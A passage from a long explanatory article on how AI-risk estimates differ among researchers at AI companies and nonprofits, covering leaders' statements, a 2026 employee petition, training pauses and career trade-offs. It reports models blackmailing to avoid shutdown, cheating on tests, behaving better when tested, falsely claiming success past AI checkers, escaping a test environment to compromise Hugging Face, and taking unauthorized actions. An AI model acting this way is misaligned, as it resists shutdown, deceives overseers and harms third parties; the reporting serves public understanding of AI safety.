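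| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | About 80% | AI kills everyone | None | Undated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | Near certainty, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Everyone dies | None | 2025 |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Same as Yudkowsky | Everyone dies | None | 2025 |

Hubinger is the only full-time company employee in the table who gave a number, so averages can't be compared. But his estimate can be roughly compared with one from Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research. Shlegeris gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years, and said he mostly agreed with his colleague Greenblatt about what would follow one. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives a chance of extinction of about 9%. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above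 10%. On this comparison, the company researcher is at least as worried as the nonprofit one.

Shlegeris's estimate is also close to Christiano's. If the annual risk were constant, Shlegeris's 35% would come to about 4% over one year and 12% over three, compared with Christiano's 4% and 15%. Nobody expects the risk to stay constant, and takeover and loss of control are defined slightly differently, but the two men are clearly not in opposing camps.

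The nonprofit researchers disagree much more with one another than with the company researchers. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. This claim is conditional on superintelligence being built that way, so it is not a p(doom). Someone who fully accepted it but thought governments had a 50% chance of preventing superintelligence would have a p(doom) of about 50%.

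Christiano is nearly as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders about what would happen if developers built superintelligence without better alignment. He thinks humans would permanently lose control and that most people could then die. His overall estimate of the risk is lower because he is much more hopeful that developers will slow down or improve their methods in time.

Greenblatt's 7% is conditional in the opposite direction. It assumes political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explained. His colleague Shlegeris was estimating the risk he actually expects when he gave 35%, so the fivefold difference between their figures doesn't show that they disagree by that much.

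### Paul Christiano's move to OpenAI's board

Christiano has moved between companies and nonprofits more than once. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, and he later led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that his new board seat includes a place on the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company and has the formal power to halt a model's release. The foundation announced that he is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

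For years Christiano was the best-known relative optimist in the field. Yudkowsky argued that alignment was too hard to solve without a new theoretical foundation, while Christiano thought researchers had a reasonable chance of aligning systems much like the ones companies were already building. His move to OpenAI only partly fits the common picture of optimists joining companies, because he wrote on joining that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

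He sounded even more worried in November. In lectures in Toronto he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He also saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

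Days later, he told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the takeover risk for the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down. He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. Otherwise, he argued, an adversary might steal a company's methods and race ahead if the company later slowed down for safety.

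*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the board member, Christiano, was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. The 10% figure suggests that his estimate had more than doubled from the 4% he gave in September, but it may have risen by less. If he was only choosing between 10% and 1% as orders of magnitude, 4% would also round to 10%, since 10% is 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. The higher figures in the press depend on how companies behave. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his three-year estimate if companies take no proactive steps, which is more than three times the overall estimate of 15% he gave in September.

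Judging by his earlier estimates, closeness to a company is unlikely to have made him more optimistic. In 2023, while he ran a nonprofit, he gave a 22% chance that AI systems would ever take over the world. By September 2026 he gave a 15% chance of loss of control in the next three years alone. He announced the 15% figure as he joined the board, so the change is probably due more to the AI systems of 2026 than to his new position.

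### Hope about the outcome and hope about the method

A researcher can be optimistic about the outcome, meaning they have a low p(doom), or about the method, meaning they think research on current models can lower p(doom) a lot. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 20%. One thinks good technical work could cut it to 10%, while the other thinks it could cut it only to 19% and that the world needs to stop building more powerful systems. A survey that measured only p(doom) would miss this disagreement.

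Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is the clearest example of optimism about the method inside a company. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, an essay subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", and said he was the most optimistic he had been about alignment. In early 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) were lying, cheating on programming tests and blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

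His main evidence that this has improved comes from automated audits. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test can prevent only by harming people, and tries to provoke the model into misbehaving, and a second AI model judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Simple fixes worked well. Anthropic added training data aimed at harmful behaviour such as blackmail, and from September 2025 its models did almost none of it in tests.

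Models sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it, so some of this improvement may not be real. Leike's team removed training data that had made one model especially likely to recognize tests. The final model recognized tests less and behaved better, so he thinks the effect is minor.

Leike gave no p(doom) and was careful about superintelligence. He wrote that researchers still work "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce, and that aligning a system they can't understand is an unsolved problem. But he thinks people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and that model can then solve the problem.

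Hubinger's conclusion sounds much darker, but he starts from almost the same view of today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to prefer the values that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, would reach after ideal reflection or those a typical human would. Leike, Marks and Shlegeris were among the people he thanked for comments. Hubinger and Leike agree that current models behave fairly well and that nobody knows how to align superintelligence. They disagree about how encouraging the recent progress is, though both work at Anthropic.

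Researchers at Redwood Research disagree with both of them about today's models. Redwood's blog post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that report success on a task when they have failed, sometimes so persuasively that another AI model assigned to check the work accepts it. This doesn't contradict Leike's audits, because a model can refuse to blackmail anyone in a staged scenario and still exaggerate its results on a long, difficult task.

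The exaggeration matters more for Leike's plan because alignment research is a long task whose results are hard to check. He admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks," his term for work whose quality is difficult to measure. He thinks the plan can succeed anyway because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. One reader replied that these measurements may miss the real problem. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake and approve it in one another's work.

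This objection is strong against relying on a single model, but weaker if people and differently trained models check the results. How much weaker depends on whether models from different companies make different mistakes, which nobody in this exchange had measured.

Christiano accepts something like Leike's plan, but with much less confidence. He told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope was for AI systems to find the solution while rapidly improving themselves. Marks described the same plan without much enthusiasm. Greenblatt puts more weight on politics. He has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", so he is hopeful about what effort could achieve, though he doesn't expect the world to make that effort. Yudkowsky and Soares reject Leike's approach altogether.

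Type of employer does not fully predict beliefs about the method either. Redwood's researchers and the company researchers all think studying current models is worthwhile, though they disagree about how those models behave. MIRI's leaders differ from both groups, as MIRI's staff did in the 2021 survey.

### Why public statements are not a random sample

Whether researchers speak publicly depends partly on their views. Hubinger and Marks posted because a colleague's resignation was spreading online. An Anthropic researcher who thought the risk was tiny had less reason to post that night, and a post might have looked like an attack on a colleague or a defence of the share sale. Researchers without strong views rarely make the news. The September statements therefore show that some senior company researchers are very worried, but not how many.

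Opinions with numbers also spread further than those without, and some people refuse to give numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has estimated the risk at 10% to 20%, but he called such estimates "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios reported that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Researchers at nonprofits may also get more requests for numbers. Shlegeris gave his 35% estimate in an online discussion after a reader asked for one. If company staff seldom answer such questions, the table will contain few company figures, whatever the staff believe.

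Employers and former employers can affect what people say, as Coxon's account of softened language suggests. Christiano's readers disagreed about whether his new role had softened his writing, and some thought his statement was starker than anything he had written before. Departing staff may also face legal limits. In 2021, OpenAI's standard exit agreement restricted criticism of the company. Christiano signed it when he left and did not discuss it publicly until readers asked him about it in 2026.

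Axios reported that critics of the companies suspect the opposite bias, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. This is a poor explanation for statements by Coxon and by researchers who call for a slowdown, because a slowdown would delay the products that justify the valuations. It is harder to rule out for general statements about how powerful future AI will be.

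The table also leaves out most of the field, including everyone at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, METR and Apollo Research. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA commenting on Coxon's posts, thought such views were common at Anthropic, less common at OpenAI and not that common at other companies such as Google DeepMind. If he is right, a table that covered every company would show less concern.

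## How much do the AI companies differ from one another?

The companies differ in what their leaders say about the risk and in how many of their staff have publicly called for caution. Anthropic ranks highest on both measures, which fits Rao's impression. But opinions vary widely inside each company, and neither measure shows the typical employee's p(doom). The companies' decisions to delay or pause some of their work in 2026 are also weak evidence, because safety incidents, investors and rivals influenced those decisions as well.

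### What the chief executives have said

| Company | Head | Recent statement | Date | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | November 2026 | 10% to 25% |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The risk of extinction is "unacceptable" | September 2026 | Would not give one |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Calls for "urgent action" before AGI arrives | July 2026 | None |
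| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Widely available "personal superintelligence" is a safeguard | July 2026 | None |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Only the estimate | Reported in September 2026 | 10% to 20% |

Both ranges come from *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), which gives no event or deadline for either. They make Musk look almost as worried as Amodei, although Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety.

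Altman has declined to put a number on the risk of extinction, but that does not mean he thinks the risk is small. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that when asked whether there was a 10% chance of extinction, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. He told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that taking OpenAI public in 2026 would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns.

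Hassabis's call for action, reported in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, does not reveal his p(doom). In 2023 he and Altman both signed a 22-word statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Fortune (2023) noted that neither Musk nor anyone from Meta signed it. Earlier that year Musk had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, so his absence does not suggest that he thought the risk was small.

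Zuckerberg's statement differs most from the others. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he argued that putting superintelligence in everyone's hands would prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future. His argument makes most sense for someone who expects people to stay in control of superintelligence, because spreading an uncontrollable system would add to the danger. The day before, Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing.

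Amodei's 25% estimate of the chance of disaster may be compatible with his statements about a very small risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argued that the risk depends on how people build and govern it. Someone who expects a 2% risk if developers are careful and a 50% risk if they are not, and who thinks the two cases are equally likely, has a p(doom) of 26%, even though they believe the right choices would make the risk very small.

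Researchers at nonprofits dispute how much careful developers could achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. He reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown in the United States alone could be enough, though Amodei did not say so explicitly.

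Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic builds frontier models partly so that its safety practices will push competitors to improve theirs, which makes sense only if good practices can greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz is right that Amodei has a motive to believe this, but the belief may have come first. Amodei wrote that this view of the risk led him to found Anthropic. If so, his optimism about careful development reflects selection rather than Anthropic's influence on him.

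The head of a company also doesn't speak for everyone who helps run it. Altman would not give a number, but Christiano, whose OpenAI roles include a seat on its foundation's board, did. In his Toronto lectures, he put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of collateral damage (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). This is higher than the roughly 10% chance of a takeover that he gave Patel, but it also covers harm short of a takeover.

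### The July 2026 petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

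Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the workers' statement as a request for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", not for a slowdown now. The statement had 1,171 signatories on 29 July, and Nolan later put the number above 1,300.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories. About a quarter (267) were anonymous, but the list still gave their employers.

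| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

At least ten of the 18 others worked at Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon, so at most eight could have worked at xAI.

The share of each company's staff who signed would be a better comparison, but it requires July headcounts, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not have to publish because both were privately owned. The signing rates would be equal only if Anthropic had 1.6 times as many employees as OpenAI. If each had 4,000 employees, for example, the rates would be 13% at Anthropic and 8% at OpenAI.

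Olson counted more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. At most about 1,060 signatories came from these companies, counting all of Google, which gives a rough estimate of just under a tenth. The true share was probably lower, because some Google signatories worked outside Google DeepMind, including a security chief at Google Cloud. However, Olson's count was not specifically for July, and a smaller workforce then would raise the share.

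Google and Meta each employ more than 50,000 people, so fewer than 0.4% of Google's employees and about 0.1% of Meta's signed. These rates are little guide to the people who build frontier models, because most staff at both companies do other work. A fair comparison would use the headcounts of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division.

These signing rates cover all staff, not just safety researchers. Many safety researchers signed, including Leike and Hubinger, but so did recruiters, sales staff and a content producer. Two companies could therefore have the same signing rate even if the worried employees were mostly safety researchers at one and mostly salespeople at the other.

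### What a signature shows about p(doom)

The signatories want governments to have the option of slowing AI development, but their signatures don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because that option could be worth having at almost any level of risk. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that the world may never need deliberate pacing but that nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. Some signatories also had other harms in mind, such as cyberattacks, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

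Seventy of the 1,134 signatories left comments, and their views differed widely within each of the four largest groups.

| Employer | A less alarmed signatory | A more alarmed signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not think the current pace was dangerous yet | Called building AI smarter than humans "insane and suicidal", especially without international rules |
| OpenAI | Hoped the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive" | Wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive |
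| Google | Thought careless pacing could do more harm than good | Worried that the company was making existential risks much more likely |
| Meta | Thought the most likely outcomes were good | Expected superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years and thought controls were not on track |

The Decoder also concluded from the comments that signing did not mean agreement. People who comment probably hold stronger views than people who only sign, so the comments can't show how common each opinion was. But they show that each company employs people at both ends of the range.

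The professional risk of signing also varied by company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Amodei and four other Anthropic founders signed, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Both companies endorsed the statement within hours, according to Fortune (2026), so their staff could sign without seeming disloyal. Meta's chief scientist signed, but Zuckerberg published his case for personal superintelligence the same day. Some of the gap between Anthropic and Meta may come from this difference in risk rather than from differences in belief.

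Not signing is also hard to interpret. An employee might think the risk is tiny, distrust the US government, or want a much stronger demand. Some may not have seen the petition on the day it appeared.

Fewer employees might have signed a stronger demand, judging by a 2025 discussion on an online forum. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted company researchers to say publicly, "please shut everyone down including me". A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, would do so. The July petition had more than 20 times as many signatories, but this does not prove him wrong, because its signatories asked only for a way to slow down later, which an employee can support while working to build the next model.

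A few comments came closer to what Soares wanted, though none of them asked for a shutdown. An OpenAI employee who works on pretraining feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and an Anthropic manager saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

Participants in the 2025 discussion also gave reasons why company staff might not speak openly. The Google DeepMind researcher thought that an employee who called the whole race insane on a podcast might lose permission to speak to the media, and he worried that senior managers would see safety researchers as troublemakers. Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, which was stronger at OpenAI. If companies differ in how safe their staff feel speaking publicly, counts of public statements reflect that difference as well as differences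 in belief.

### Delays and pauses

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work after a series of security incidents across the industry, including one in which its models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training, after its model Claude took unauthorized actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

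Judging by their conduct, OpenAI seemed the more worried of the two companies in mid-August, but by September they seemed about equally worried. The shift probably reflects when each company disclosed its problems rather than a change in belief. Some people in the industry thought the July petition had caused the pauses. Even so, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, according to Nolan. In September it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety problems.

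Anthropic's largest delay came in November, when Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had limited how its own staff could use one new model as well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that more than 100 employees were moving from building models to safety and security work.

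These measures are evidence of what a company believes only if a less worried company would have acted differently. Almost any company would pause after its models hacked into another business, so the August pauses are weak evidence. The November delay is better evidence because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

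A company that thought extinction very unlikely could still have had reasons to delay. It would want to protect its weights anyway, because they are a valuable commercial asset. Democrats had promised to regulate AI in the new Congress, which was due to meet in January. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record share sale on 19 November, and its share price rose by about 7% after it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

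Readers of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) disagreed about whether the delay was real. One suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that a fake pause would provoke an employee to expose it. The second argument is fairly strong, since more than 500 Anthropic employees had signed the July petition and a company that misleads its shareholders risks lawsuits. It makes an outright lie unlikely, but a real pause could still have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

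Critics of Anthropic judged its record very differently. Shortly before the share sale, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the day of the sale, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and Coxon spoke at the protest. Mowshowitz thinks its conduct is mixed, because it sometimes but not always gives up short-term advantages to do the right thing.

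Continuing to build AI doesn't show that a company's leaders think the risk is low. One reader of StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%, so the company should continue despite the high risk. A company that put the two risks at 2% and 4% would make the same choice. The decision depends on how much safer the company thinks it is than its rivals, and leaders have an incentive to overestimate that.

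Competition also makes it hard for companies to act on a wish for everyone to slow down. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one, but Anthropic itself is trying a wait of only 14 days. A company that wants its rivals to slow down too might do this, but so might one that wants credit for a rule it won't follow alone. Antitrust law is another obstacle because it can limit agreements between competitors, as a Google researcher noted in a comment on the petition.

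Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Altman told Shontell he would defy his investors if OpenAI needed to pause or stop. Neither named a p(doom) at which his company would stop. If a company published such a threshold and kept to it, outsiders could infer from its continued work that its leaders' estimate was still below that level.

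## Why would a researcher's risk estimate decide where to work?

A risk estimate alone is a poor guide to where someone should work, because the choice should depend on how much good a particular job would do. Two researchers with the same p(doom) can reasonably choose opposite employers if they disagree about what could prevent a catastrophe. Sorting could also happen because people take jobs for pay or prestige and their beliefs then shift to justify the choice. Researchers' accounts of their own careers give some support to both explanations, but nobody has collected the data that would show which matters more.

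### Two researchers with the same p(doom)

Suppose a researcher can either do safety work at a frontier company or work outside the companies on laws, treaties or campaigns to slow the development of more powerful AI. How much each job helps depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the companies will solve it anyway and neither job matters. If it is moderately hard, careful work on real models could decide the outcome. If it is very hard, today's methods will fail whatever the companies' researchers do, and slowing development helps more.

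The numbers in this table are invented. One unit is a cut of one in a million in the chance of catastrophe.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is middling | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 30% | 90% |
| Cut from company safety work | 0 units | 3 units | 0.2 units |
| Cut from outside work for restraint | 0 units | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| How likely researcher C thinks this is | 0% | 80% | 20% |
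| How likely researcher D thinks this is | 45% | 10% | 45% |

Each researcher's p(doom) is the average of the three chances of catastrophe, weighted by how likely they think each case is. For C it is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%, or 42%. For D it is 0.45 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.45 × 90%, or about 44%.

The same weights give the value of each job. For C, company work is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.44 units and outside work is worth 1. For D, company work is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.39 units and outside work is worth 0.55. C should join a company because C thinks good technical work could still change the outcome. D should not, because D expects alignment to be either so easy that nobody needs help or so hard that company work barely matters.

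The chance that alignment is easy doesn't affect the decision, because neither job helps in that case. With these numbers, company work is the better choice for anyone who thinks the middling case is at least 0.4 times as likely as the hard one. Someone who gives the easy case 80%, the middling case 15% and the hard case 5% has a p(doom) of about 10% and should join a company. So should C, whose p(doom) is four times as high.

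In this example, a p(doom) above about 73% does settle where to work, because nobody can reach that level without thinking the hard case much more likely than the middling one. Everyone above it should work outside, while below it the choice can go either way. The 2021 survey results looked a little like this, with MIRI's staff giving far higher estimates than everyone else and the other employers' estimates overlapping. But the threshold depends on the example's invented numbers, and MIRI's staff could have become so pessimistic after they joined.

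Many nonprofits don't work for restraint. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research study current models from outside the companies, and most of their work is useful in the same cases as company safety work. Choosing between them and a company therefore depends more on practical matters. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher who was about to join a company's safety team, lists among the advantages of a company better access to unreleased models and computing power, and a shorter path from a finding to a product that uses it. The main advantage it gives for working outside is the freedom to pursue one's own questions. According to the essay, most of the promising research programmes started outside the companies, including Redwood's work on using AI systems that nobody can trust. If practical matters decide such choices, company and Redwood researchers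 could easily have similar risk estimates, as their public statements suggest they do.

Skill can also outweigh belief, and D should join the company after all if D would be more than 1.4 times as productive there as outside. A researcher's beliefs only affect where they work if an employer makes an offer. The same essay notes that far more people want to join company safety teams than the companies can hire, so many people who work outside may have wanted to work inside.

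### The cost of speeding up AI

Company safety work can also do harm by bringing dangerous systems closer. A model that reliably does what people want is more useful, so it attracts customers and investment. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers regard it as an alignment technique, but it has arguably sped up the whole field.

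Suppose a safety job at a company speeds up AI development enough to do some number of units of harm if alignment is middling or hard, and none if it is easy. C rules out the easy case and so expects the full harm, while D thinks there is a 55% chance of it.

| Cost of speeding up AI | C's company job | C's outside job | D's company job | D's outside job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 2.44 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
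| 1 unit | 1.44 | 1.00 | −0.16 | 0.55 |
| 2 units | 0.44 | 1.00 | −0.71 | 0.55 |
| 3 units | −0.56 | 1.00 | −1.26 | 0.55 |

C should leave the company once the cost passes 1.44 units, and the job does more harm than good once the cost passes 2.44. For D, that second threshold is 0.71. At 2 units, even someone certain that alignment is moderately difficult would do just as much good outside the company. Above 2 units, working outside is better whatever someone believes about the difficulty of alignment.

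Nobody knows how much safety work at AI companies increases risk by speeding up AI. 80,000 Hours thinks safety roles speed it up less than most other jobs at those companies do, and often reduce risk more than they increase it. It also mentions that speed could help, because if developers wait while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, they may later make a sudden leap that leaves less time to study systems of intermediate ability.

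According to the guide, a company that makes an offer presumably expects better work from that person than from the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, a good recruit does more harm. This makes it unconvincing to dismiss the harm, as some people do, on the grounds that somebody else would take the job anyway.

### Two moves to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic that November. Both explained their reasons at length, and neither thought the risk was low.

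Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years studying AI risk before he moved to Anthropic. In the essay announcing the move, he put the chance that companies like Anthropic destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence and that none should be allowed to build it with today's knowledge. He also expected to be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. His move goes against the idea that people choose employers who share their risk estimates.

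He went for one particular job, helping to write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should think and behave. He thought his background suited it unusually well, and he wanted to see the practical side of problems he had written about from a distance. He raised the serious objection that writing "do not take over the world" into such a document is easy, and that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey it. He gave this some weight but thought the work was worth trying.

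Carlsmith also addressed the view that Anthropic makes the world worse. He thought it probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can set safety standards, study the newest models and publish evidence of danger. But he was less sure than he wanted to be, and he distrusted any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He didn't think the answer settled whether he should work there. Someone can do good work at an organization that does harm overall, and he thought several people he knew were doing so.

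Others told Carlsmith that safety-minded people should work outside the companies to restrain them. He supports restraint, but he thinks one of its main purposes is to gain time for technical progress. The example of C and D is therefore simplified, because it treats the two kinds of work as independent. If a delay helps only when researchers use the extra time well, each kind of work is worth more when someone is also doing the other.

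Karnofsky's case is more about strategy. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave roughly even odds that things go well if the world stays as reckless as it is. "Going well" is vague, so the remaining probability is not exactly a p(doom), but he is clearly not optimistic about the outcome. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten.

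He thinks a company at the frontier can reduce the risk in three ways that outsiders cannot match. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract recruits and customers through a reputation for responsibility, which pushes rivals to compete on safety. It can also tell the world how the most powerful models behave. He compares the first to a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded for farm animals. Activists persuaded companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, which cost the companies little and improved many hens' lives, while efforts to pass new laws moved slowly. But the activists did not work for those companies, so the comparison supports outside pressure as much as work inside.

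Karnofsky also argued that working at an AI company does little harm by speeding up AI. He told the interviewer, Wiblin, that too many companies and investors simply want to win, whereas many people think everyone wants to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies, because others would take over the money and much of the talent.

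This argument was stronger in July 2025 than it is now. Since then, company employees have signed the July 2026 petition and OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown. People who want a joint slowdown are in the trap that Karnofsky said did not exist. He could reply that Meta's chief executive still wants everyone to have superintelligence and that signing a petition is easier than pausing. But anyone who joined a company because its rivals would never slow down now has reason to check whether that is still true.

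Karnofsky had another reason for working at Anthropic, unrelated to the level of risk. He is married to its president and admitted that he was "not exactly a neutral party". Nonprofits can offer independence, but nobody would have seen him as independent wherever he worked. He therefore gave up less by working at Anthropic than most people would, and he did not recommend it to everyone.

### The case that company safety work does harm

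Ellen (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that a safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should expect to do more harm than good. He thinks nobody can invent general methods to contain AI systems while other engineers keep making them more complex. He also argues that techniques for inspecting and steering models help companies turn them into products, and that managers under pressure from competitors can move safety researchers to other work. In his view, a visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

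Ellen's doubts about containing the systems amount to near certainty that alignment is hard, and anyone who accepts them should see almost no value in company work, even if it speeds up AI very little. His point about recruitment and lobbying counts against the job however hard alignment is. Researchers do risk being reassigned, but reassignment can also move people into safety work, as Anthropic's transfer of staff in November 2026 shows.

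*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* gives a different reason why safety work could do harm. Company leaders and governments can easily see some safety problems and are unlikely to release a system until those are solved, so solving them mostly brings the release forward. Other problems are so obscure that leaders would release a system without noticing them, so work on these is more valuable.

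This argument assumes that companies wait when they see a problem. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are some evidence that they do. Ellen expects companies to press ahead under competitive pressure. If he is right, they will release flawed systems anyway, and solving even the obvious problems makes the world safer. The two arguments reach the same conclusion, but their assumptions are hard to combine.

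In a 2025 online debate, one writer advised software engineers against working at frontier companies, arguing that most safety work there enables or excuses the building of bigger models. A reader replied that if a company had even a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, raising it to 20.01% would be a huge achievement for one person. Another reader thought the companies were only pretending to try. After several exchanges, the two readers agreed that they were divided over how alignment would be solved. One expected successful alignment to look like ordinary machine-learning research, and the other doubted that more of the work that had created the problem would solve it. Both believed that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so comparing their values of p(doom) would not have explained their disagreement.

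80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen in a public reply. It thinks company jobs, including some outside the safety teams, can be the best career step for some of its readers.

### Joining to change opinions inside

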